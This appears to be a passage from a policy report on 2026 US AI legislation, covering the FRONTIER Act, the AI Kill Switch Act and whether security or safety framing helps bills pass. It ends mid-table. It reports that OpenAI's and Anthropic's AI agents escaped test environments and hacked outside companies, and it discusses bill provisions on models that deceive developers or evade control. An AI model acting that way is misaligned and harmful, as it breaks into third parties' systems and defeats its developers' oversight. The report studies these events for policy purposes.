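The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed the bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July. MeriTalk reported the vote as 219 to 206, but the roll call on LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026) shows 216 to 212. The Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war* also reports 212 votes against, 205 of them from Democrats. The incident program therefore reached the fourth label on the scale of progress, passage by one chamber.

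Republican leaders made the bill harder for Democrats to accept by planning to merge it with a disputed measure on voter eligibility, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported. Democrats on the Rules Committee tried to stop the merger but lost 8 to 4, according to the House Rules Committee's *Vote No. 404*.

The Senate never debated its committee's version because a 14 July vote to take it up received 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. Staff from the two chambers still began negotiating in September, using the House's bill and the Senate committee's text.

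In mid-November the law firm Holland & Knight reported in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees would meet the following week to settle the remaining disputes. The firm thought the act would probably still become law, once negotiators had removed or changed various partisan House provisions. Its list of major disputes includes total spending, Iran and shipbuilding but no AI provision. Whether the incident program became law therefore seemed to depend mostly on the rest of the bill.

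Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, expected Congress to settle the defense act and defense spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. A compromise on Iran was close by early December. Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as saying negotiators were "90% there" on a temporary spending bill, with government funding due to run out on 11 December.

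That agreement would remove one obstacle to the defense act, but as of 4 December neither chamber had voted on a final text of the act. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

### Did the order take pressure off Congress?

Members who wanted to avoid the subject could point to the order and wait for results. The order also showed Republicans that their president opposed compulsory review. H.R. 9363, which appeared 16 days later, also denied regulatory power, so Congress could seem to be following the White House.

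The timing is weak evidence, though, because Congress already preferred voluntary measures. A year before the order, the sponsors of the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act had said that it imposed no regulation, and section 6601 became law in December 2025 without binding any developer. H.R. 9363 would probably have looked similar if Trump had not signed the order.

Until June, a critic of S.5616 could say that it would give the government a dangerous new power to keep American models off the market. The export controls in the Anthropic episode showed that officials could already do this, at least for a while, with no published standard. A statute could therefore now protect companies by setting criteria and deadlines and allowing an appeal. Trahan used the episode to argue for federal standards, and other legislators said it was a chance for Congress to take back control of AI policy.

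In his response to the order, before the controls, Amodei had already asked for mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block high-risk models. Anthropic was a leading developer, but its competitors may not have wanted such a law, and it may have expected to do well under rules it helped to shape.

The order's technical work might also help if Congress decided to require testing, since the NSA would already have benchmarks and some experience using them. The benchmarks would need changes before they could support fines, because a company can't fairly be punished for crossing a secret threshold.

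The June controls probably strengthened the case for a statute more than the order weakened it. By the end of July, members had new bills on testing and emergency shutdowns, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed by then that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

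## July–December 2026: bills introduced after AI agents broke into outside systems

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its AI agents had done it. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off while testing how well the agents could hack, and the agents had escaped the closed test environment. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Lau and colleagues, a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet.

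Neither company had meant its models to attack outsiders. The break-ins gave members of Congress a real example of AI acting beyond its developer's control. Romney's bill would have excluded that danger from mandatory federal tests. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the OpenAI case that week when she cosponsored the FRONTIER Act. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, according to Saxena.

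The break-ins influenced the first bills less than the dates suggest. Senator Mark Warner introduced a testing bill on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The 74-page FRONTIER Act is time-stamped the next morning, but its sponsors had published a draft in early June. The break-ins probably had more influence on what members asked for afterwards. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that one sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted new language on containing models and a committee vote in September. By mid-September, the lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a hearing in November.

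### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have made frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. CAISI would have overseen them, with $300 million over three years. In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI. The main duties and the limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

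As many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over the draft because it covered so many subjects, so the sponsors split it up. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, dates the introduction to 23 July. Crowell & Moring give June, the month the draft came out. The first six sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, and the bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

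The FRONTIER Act counts as a safety bill. Its full title is about risk, transparency and evaluation, and it has no findings section. It covers weapons and cyberattacks, but also loss of control and models that deceive their developers. Its sponsors talked mainly about protecting the public from catastrophe under a single national standard. National security is a small part of the case for it, though Houchin mentioned staying ahead of adversaries and the official in charge would have "AI Security" in the job title.

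### Which developers and which dangers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its size, measured over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
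| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit, and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside assessor |

A company has to meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that raised $20 billion and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, no matter how dangerous its models were.

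The new under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the bill requires the office to consider gains in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. A model as far below the threshold as DeepSeek's V3 would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

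- the model helps someone develop or release a CBRN or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act seems to fix a weakness in Romney's bill, whose baseline would have risen as smaller models improved. It exempts information that people can get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse its model's advice on pathogens by pointing to another chatbot that gives the same advice.

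### Safety plans, incident reports and assessors

A large developer would have a year after enactment to publish its safety plan. The plan would have to explain how the company decides that a model is too risky, how it protects the weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company would write the plan, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements. A company that violated its own plan would be breaking the law and could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

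The bill would require every frontier developer to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If lives were at immediate risk, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Reportable incidents include theft of weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. The bill exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but has no such exemption for loss of control. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, even though it began in a test.

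The assessors would have the harder job of judging whether a company's plan is good enough, while the auditors would check whether the company followed it. The assessors, which the bill calls "independent verification organizations", would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the under secretary at least every six months. Alstott had proposed something similar in 2023.

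An assessor chosen by the company would apply an unusual standard, which is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage has an expected harm of $50 million, so it would pass easily if it were expected to produce $1 billion in benefits. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or how to compare them with deaths, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

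Some provisions would guard against the choice of a friendly assessor. Assessors would have to prove they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licenses if models they approved turned out to be too dangerous. But victims of a disaster could sue an assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

The bill also doesn't expressly require a company to make the changes an assessor recommends. The company must answer each report by describing what it has done or will do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on that answer. If the danger is imminent, the assessor must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

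Assessments would not happen soon, because the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers would have another year after the first suitable assessor got its license. If the office licensed one as soon as the rules were ready, the developers' deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment. The bill sets no date for issuing that first license, so slow licensing could delay the whole system.

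### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop or limit the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. This definition gives the Secretary more freedom than the word "imminent" suggests. A risk can be present even when no attack is close, so a Secretary could argue that any dangerous model meets the definition.

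The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order.
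4. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

Anyone who violated an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years, the same maximum as in Romney's bill. An order would be much less effective against a model whose weights were already public.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit looks like a response to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Officials could try to avoid the limit by giving a different national security reason, or by describing the danger as less than catastrophic.

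Even under the bill, Anthropic might not have reached a court before the June controls ended, because they lasted only about two weeks and judges could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. But the bill would normally have given Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the jailbreak first, and it would have required the Secretary to explain the decision to Congress within three days.

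### The new under secretary and Romney's office

Both the FRONTIER Act and Romney's S.5616 would put an under secretary in the Commerce Department in charge of frontier models. The jobs are quite different:

| | FRONTIER Act | S.5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the Commerce Secretary | Confirmed by the Senate; national security experience required |
| Resources | None specified, apart from registration fees | $50 million, staff from eight agencies, up to 50 special hires |
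| Dangers | CBRN and cyber weapons, serious crimes by autonomous AI, loss of control | CBRN and cyber risks |
| Who evaluates | Licensed assessors, for the largest developers | The developer, using the office's test |
| Review before release | None | Up to 90 days |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | The under secretary, with an appeal to the Secretary |
| What they can stop | Training, internal use and release | Release |

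Unlike Romney's bill, the FRONTIER Act has no release review. A company could release a model without approval as long as it published the required report, and the government would intervene only if someone found a serious danger. This would make most releases less burdensome, but it relies heavily on assessors and companies to report dangers.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. The officer would have to finish three sets of rules and set up two reporting systems within 180 days, but the bill authorizes no money for this work. The registration fees may cover only the cost of registration. In June the sponsors had planned to give similar work to CAISI, which already existed and had a budget.

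### What states could no longer do

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people and companies use AI, and apply laws that don't single out AI developers.

"New" could mean that existing state laws survive, but the bill also stops states from enforcing such obligations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. California had passed its law in 2025, so the sponsors clearly meant to displace existing laws too.

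This preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. It also seems to begin at enactment, while companies would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. During that year, a developer might have no duty to publish a plan under either state or federal law. States also couldn't require safety plans from developers of models below 10^26 operations, to which the federal duties don't apply, even if one of those models was dangerous.

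### Supporters and critics

Two software and technology trade groups supported the June draft, while the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and several consumer groups criticized its preemption of state laws, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue". Sacha Haworth, who had also opposed the 2025 moratorium, said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

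The narrower bill won over some of the critics. Public Knowledge, one of the consumer groups, now supports it, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, whose *What They're Saying* collects praise from nine organizations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he thought it would be difficult to pass. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute liked it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

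Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act's light touch. In 2025 Dean Ball, then at the same think tank, had attacked the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. The FRONTIER Act requires more paperwork than that bill, but it doesn't make companies hand over their model weights before a release.

None of the nine organizations is an AI developer, so the developers' position is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the state laws in New York and Illinois. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Kern argued that this would make them less resistant to a similar federal law. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei repeated his call for mandatory testing and said it should cover both open and closed models. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said both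 large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits.

The broader technology industry mainly wants one set of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that the states had acted because Congress hadn't. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia as objecting to a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit was in the June draft, but the bill would limit the states permanently, so his objection applies more strongly to the bill.

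As far as the public record shows, President Trump has not endorsed the FRONTIER Act or any of the other bills. In March the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would set a national standard, but its licensed assessors and shutdown orders are hard to describe as minimally burdensome. By signing it, Trump would also give up some of his own freedom to restrict models, months after his administration had used it.

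### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow a system down or turn it off. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for defying an emergency order. It is a safety bill by title and scope, although it relies on a security department.

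The bill covers a system only if the computing for it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As chips get cheaper, the same training run could fall below the computing threshold. Read literally, the earnings threshold would exempt a new model, which has no earnings from the previous year.

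The bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside "structured testing", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and one of the models they used was an unreleased prototype. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with three under the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act is probably the better response to what happened in July.

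Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill before the end of the year. As of 26 November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

### Testing standards, liability and a ban

Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. Crowell & Moring describes a SAFE AI Act in the AI framework that Warner released the same month. That act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and would ban software designed to bypass AI safeguards. The two descriptions overlap, so they may refer to the same proposal. The ban would need an exception for researchers, who use such software to find weaknesses. The Secure AI Development Act is best classed as mixed, because its title refers to security and its incident system covers safety.

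Josh Gottheimer, who had worked on the guidance against model theft in 2025, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct NIST to write standards for organizations that use AI agents, with several layers of protection in case one fails. NIST can't enforce standards by itself, so this is mainly a capacity provision. The bill is also mixed, because its title is about loss of control but its content is closer to ordinary cybersecurity.

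The Thune–Klobuchar bill on high-impact AI systems, which died with the previous Congress, also came back in 2026. It counts as a safety bill because the earlier version covered harms from AI in general. John Thune, by then Senate majority leader, was the only sponsor who could schedule floor votes. He loses that power in January, when the Democrats take over the Senate.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most far-reaching of these bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in both chambers in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down.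 The agents that broke into Hugging Face would already qualify if one of these abilities were enough, but a ban that required all of them might come too late to stop a dangerous model.

Other members preferred to let victims sue. Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy turned Hawley's liability proposal into the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan has a similar bill, the CLAIM Act. Neither bill would need a new regulator, but a company that caused a disaster might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

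| Bill | Lead sponsors | Framing | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Safety | Binding duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Safety | Binding duties |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner | Mixed | Testing framework, voluntary reporting |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer | Mixed | Standards |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune, Klobuchar | Safety | Binding duties, in the 2023 version |
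| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Safety | A ban and a pause |

None of these bills had become law by 4 December, and none appears to have got past introduction.

### What the elections change

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats in November, compared with 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted. That figure includes voters who were angry about electricity bills or a data center near their home, so it is weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models.

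The new majorities can hold hearings and bring bills to the floor, which Johnson had declined to do before the elections. They can't pass a contested law alone. In the Senate they are four votes short of the 60 they usually need. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

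Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work from them. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, is drafting his own testing and disclosure bill. Scott Wiener, who will join the House, wrote California's frontier safety law and so has a personal reason to defend it against preemption.

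Trahan has already started to change the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive and the federal law would replace only weaker ones. It would also:

- create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department;
- let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards;
- expand incident reporting;
- require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

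The first two changes address gaps in the original, which did little to set up its office and let companies ignore their assessors' advice. The change on state laws brings Trahan closer to Lieu, who has said he would reject a federal ceiling. But it removes much of what the industry would get in return for new duties, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her bill would then suit her own party better but lose its leading Republican, whom she may need to win over the Senate and Trump.

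The elections also made a deal in December less likely. Republicans have a reason to settle now, while they can still get preemption, but Kern pointed out that Democrats could wait and push for stronger safeguards next year.

### What ends on 3 January

All the bills in the table expire when this Congress ends, unless they become law first. So do Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the liability bills, and H.R. 9363, which would give CAISI a basis in law. Obernolte had hoped to combine parts of the June package for a House vote in December, and Lieu still wanted his bill passed. The package and Lieu's bill would each need a two-thirds vote under suspension of the rules, a special rule from the Republican-controlled Rules Committee, or inclusion in a larger bill.

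Expiry affects Trahan least, because she had not published the full text of her new version by late November and can introduce it in January under a new number, with her party in control of the committees. Obernolte can also reintroduce the original, but he would be in the minority and need Democrats to take it up.

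## Security-framed and safety-framed bills compared

By 4 December 2026, Congress had enacted six of the measures in the table below, in whole or in part. Five had a security framing and none had a safety framing. This record appears to strongly favor the security argument, although all six measures passed inside a defense act and none lets the government stop a company from releasing a model.

### The measures side by side

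"Introduced" here covers any bill that no committee has voted on. "None" under "Vehicle" means the sponsors had not attached the bill to a larger one.

| Measure | Framing | Request | Committee | Vehicle | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (2023) | Security | Capacity | Senate Health | None | Introduced |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (2023) | Safety | Binding duties | Senate Commerce | None | Reported |
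| S.4178, Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Innovation | Capacity | Senate Commerce | None | Reported |
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Mixed | Capacity | Senate Energy | None | Introduced |
| NSA AI Security Center (2024) | Security | Capacity | Senate Intelligence | NDAA | Enacted inside another law |
| S.5616, Romney bill (2024) | Security | Binding duties | Senate Commerce | None | Introduced |
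| H.R. 3919, became section 6601 (2025) | Security | Capacity | House Intelligence | NDAA | Enacted in part |
| Section 1513, security of Pentagon suppliers (2025) | Security | Condition of sale | Armed Services | NDAA | Enacted inside another law |
| Section 1535, AI Futures Steering Committee (2025) | Mixed | Capacity | Armed Services | NDAA | Enacted inside another law |
| DeepSeek bans (2025) | Security | Foreign restriction | Armed Services, Intelligence | NDAA | Enacted inside another law |
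| COINS Act (2025) | Security | Foreign restriction | Senate Banking, House Financial Services | NDAA | Enacted inside another law |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Security | Foreign restriction | Senate amendment | NDAA, then dropped | Passed one chamber |
| S.2938, Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Mixed | Binding duties | Senate Commerce | None | Introduced |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts (2025–2026) | Security | Foreign restriction | House Foreign Affairs | NDAA, pending | Reported |
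| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act (2026) | Security | Capacity | House Science | None | Reported |
| H.R. 9333, AI flaw reporting (2026) | Security | Capacity | House Science | None | Reported |
| Defense Department AI incident program (2026) | Mixed | Capacity | House Armed Services | NDAA, pending | Passed one chamber |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Safety | Binding duties | House Energy and Commerce, Science | None | Introduced |
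| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Safety | Binding duties | House Homeland Security | None | Introduced |

The Steering Committee counts as mixed because its title favors neither framing and its work covers both adversaries' progress and the risks of the Pentagon's own advanced AI. The incident program counts as mixed because it covers accidents as well as attacks. The comparison omits several bills from the second half of 2026, including Warner's testing bill and the superintelligence ban. None of these has advanced past introduction, and adding them would make the safety and mixed groups look less successful mainly because the added bills are new.

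Counting the three chip bills separately gives 21 measures, 13 of them security-framed. Congress enacted five of those 13, none of the three safety-framed bills and one of the four mixed measures. It didn't enact the remaining measure, S.4178, which its sponsors presented mainly as a way to support innovation.

These figures overstate the advantage of a security framing. Six of the 13 restrict dealings with foreign buyers, investors or products, and no safety bill in the table contains anything similar. The table also includes the defense sections largely because they became law. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown University project behind the AGORA database, found 37 AI-related sections in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The table has only a few of them, and almost none of the proposals that the defense committees turned down.

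### Binding duties against binding duties

Congress has enacted none of the five bills that would put binding duties on private developers. Only the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which was framed around safety, cleared a committee. It would probably also have burdened frontier developers the least of the five, since its duties depended mostly on how people used AI.

S.5616 and S.2938 are the most similar pair. Both had the same compute threshold and bipartisan sponsors, and both went to the same committee and never advanced past introduction. The main difference is that S.2938 covered many dangers besides weapons and cyberattacks.

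Comparing S.5616 with S.2938 doesn't clearly show whether the framing made a difference, because Congress had two weeks to consider S.5616 and has had fourteen months to consider S.2938. S.5616 was also more demanding, since it would have let officials prohibit a model's release.

Later events are better evidence. Nobody appears to have revived Romney's text in the next Congress, although anyone who thought a narrow security case could win support for binding duties had a reason to try. S.2938 gained another Republican sponsor. House members wrote their own binding duties in two 2026 bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and framed both around safety. The first draft of the FRONTIER Act came out before the public learned of the break-ins by AI agents.

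### Capacity provisions against capacity provisions

Nine measures only tell government bodies to study, test, advise or plan. Sorted by framing and by committee, Congress enacted these:

| | Defense or intelligence committee | Another committee |
|---|---|---|
| Security framing | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Mixed or innovation framing | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Whether a bill became law was much more closely associated with its committee than with its framing. All three that became law were among the four defense and intelligence measures. If three of the nine bills had been chosen at random, that would have happened in only 4 of the 84 possible combinations, or about 1 time in 21. This is weak evidence, because the nine aren't a random sample and reclassifying one or two would change the result.

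Todd Young sponsored versions of both the NSA guidance on AI theft, which became law, and S.4178, which did not. Almost everything else differed, including the framing, the committee, the size of the request, the Congress and the president.

H.R. 9363 is a more useful comparison because it is framed around security but covers the same Commerce Department office as S.4178. It has not been attached to a defense bill and has so far reached the same stage as S.4178, though it has had less than six months to advance.

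By contrast, the provision creating the AI Futures Steering Committee, which deals with artificial general intelligence, passed inside a defense title. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had backed both S.5616 and S.2938, says the final section drew on section 1626 of the Senate's defense bill and section 235 of the House's, and that it helped shape both. The group presented the committee as preparation for "tomorrow's AI risks". But an advocacy group has an interest in claiming credit, and the members who wrote the two sections may have wanted the committee for quite different reasons.

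Kraus points out that an earlier version of the act defined artificial general intelligence as AI with the potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The final text uses the term without defining it. Negotiators were willing to keep the subject in the law, at least when it created new duties only for senior defense officials.

Other provisions of the same act resemble those in a safety bill. Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track the fairness, transparency and trustworthiness of the AI it uses, and section 6603 calls for testing standards based on risk. Neither section applies to what a company does with its own models.

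### How much the vehicle explains

ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that most came from defense authorization acts and applied to national security, and that the most common area of use was military and public safety.

ETO's sample includes only enacted law, so it cannot give a success rate or show that the defense act improves a proposal's chances. That would require counting the failures as well. The Pentagon also buys a lot of AI, so the committees that oversee it write many AI provisions that nobody would think of putting in another bill.

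Adding a proposal to the defense bill also doesn't guarantee that it will become law. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate as part of the bill, but negotiators then removed it. They also kept out the preemption of state AI laws, after more than 290 state lawmakers had written to Congress to oppose it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. Supporters had defended both proposals as ways to beat China, but the first would have hurt Nvidia and the second would have hurt the states, both of which are powerful.

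An AI bill can also pass without a security argument or the defense act. In January 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The law places a binding duty on private companies that run online platforms to remove sexual images, including deepfakes, that people publish without the subject's consent. Hardly any member of Congress wanted to defend the conduct it targeted, and the companies that train frontier models had little to lose from it.

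### The size of the request

Bills that ask for little pass more easily in the states too. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* sorted bills by subject and found that those on responsible governance had the highest success rate, with 44 of 114 passing (38.6%). Brookings suspects that these are standard proposals to build institutions, which meet little ideological resistance. That explanation is a guess, but the NDAA can't explain the state results, because state legislatures have no equivalent.

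Modest requirements weren't enough to get a bill through Congress. The biosecurity assessment of 2023, S.4178 and H.R. 9363 all would have required little, and none is law. The COINS Act passed even though it binds American investors and carries penalties. But it governs dealings with foreign adversaries, so it isn't a good guide to how Congress would treat duties on American AI developers.

A proposal's size seems to matter most once it is in the defense act. Negotiators on that act kept the advice in H.R. 3919 and cut its more demanding parts.

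### Timing

Except for S.5616, the time a bill spent in Congress explains little about whether it became law. Senators introduced S.4178 in April 2024 and the proposal for an NSA center in May. The proposal became law that December, and S.4178 died a few days later. H.R. 3919 became law in shortened form after six months, while S.2938 stayed in committee for more than twice as long.

The defense act's calendar matters more, because a proposal has to be ready while the committees are drafting the act or negotiating its final text. Romney's bill came too late for that year's act, but H.R. 3919 came in time for the House Intelligence Committee's annual bill.

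Events can also help a bill. The Nvidia affair and the elections seem to have helped the chip bills, but the July break-ins haven't yet helped the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether the framing opens the route

Comparing only provisions in the defense act can hide an effect of framing. If a security argument helps a bill only by getting it into the act, and being in the act then gets it passed, the comparison will find no effect of framing, even though framing got some of the provisions there. The small table of capacity provisions could have this problem.

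A bill's committee seems to depend mostly on which agency would do the work. S.5616 was a security bill on every test, but it would have created an office in the Commerce Department and went to the Commerce Committee. H.R. 9363, also framed around security, went to the Science Committee because it concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The AI Kill Switch Act is framed around safety, but it relies on the Department of Homeland Security and went to that department's committee. S.2938 is an exception, since the Energy Department would have run its program but the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

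A bill reaches the intelligence committees by assigning work to the NSA, not by mentioning terrorists. A security framing can help indirectly, because it makes the NSA or the Pentagon a natural choice for the work. A sponsor who uses that framing but chooses a civilian agency gets much less from it.

The route a sponsor expects a bill to take also influences its framing and size. Sponsors who sit on the Intelligence Committee will write bills about espionage because that's what their committee can pass, and sponsors who expect to need the defense authorization act will keep their requests small. Because sponsors choose framing, size and route together, twenty-one measures are far too few to separate the effects of each, and the classification of several is open to dispute.

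With data privacy, too, the effect of framing is hard to separate from other differences between the bills. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a general privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor. In March 2024 the House voted 414 to 0 to stop data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and other adversaries, and the measure became law a month later as part of a foreign aid package. The security bill did impose a binding duty on American companies, but it required far less of them than the general privacy bill and was attached to legislation that was more likely to pass.

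### Experiments and surveys

An experiment can separate the effect of a bill's message from the effect of its legislative route, because the researcher decides who sees which message. In the closest such experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email presented AI policy as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, and included a story, expert information or just background on the think tank. The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance.

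Emails with stories raised engagement by 34% over the background emails, and emails with expert information raised it by 28%. Framing the issue around economic competition rather than ethics made no difference. This is decent evidence that lawmakers' offices will listen to either kind of argument, but clicking a link takes almost no effort. The emails also didn't cover bioweapons or stolen models, and the experiment didn't test how lawmakers would vote.

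Polls offer a rougher comparison. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, asked about several forms of oversight:

| | All voters | Republicans | Democrats |
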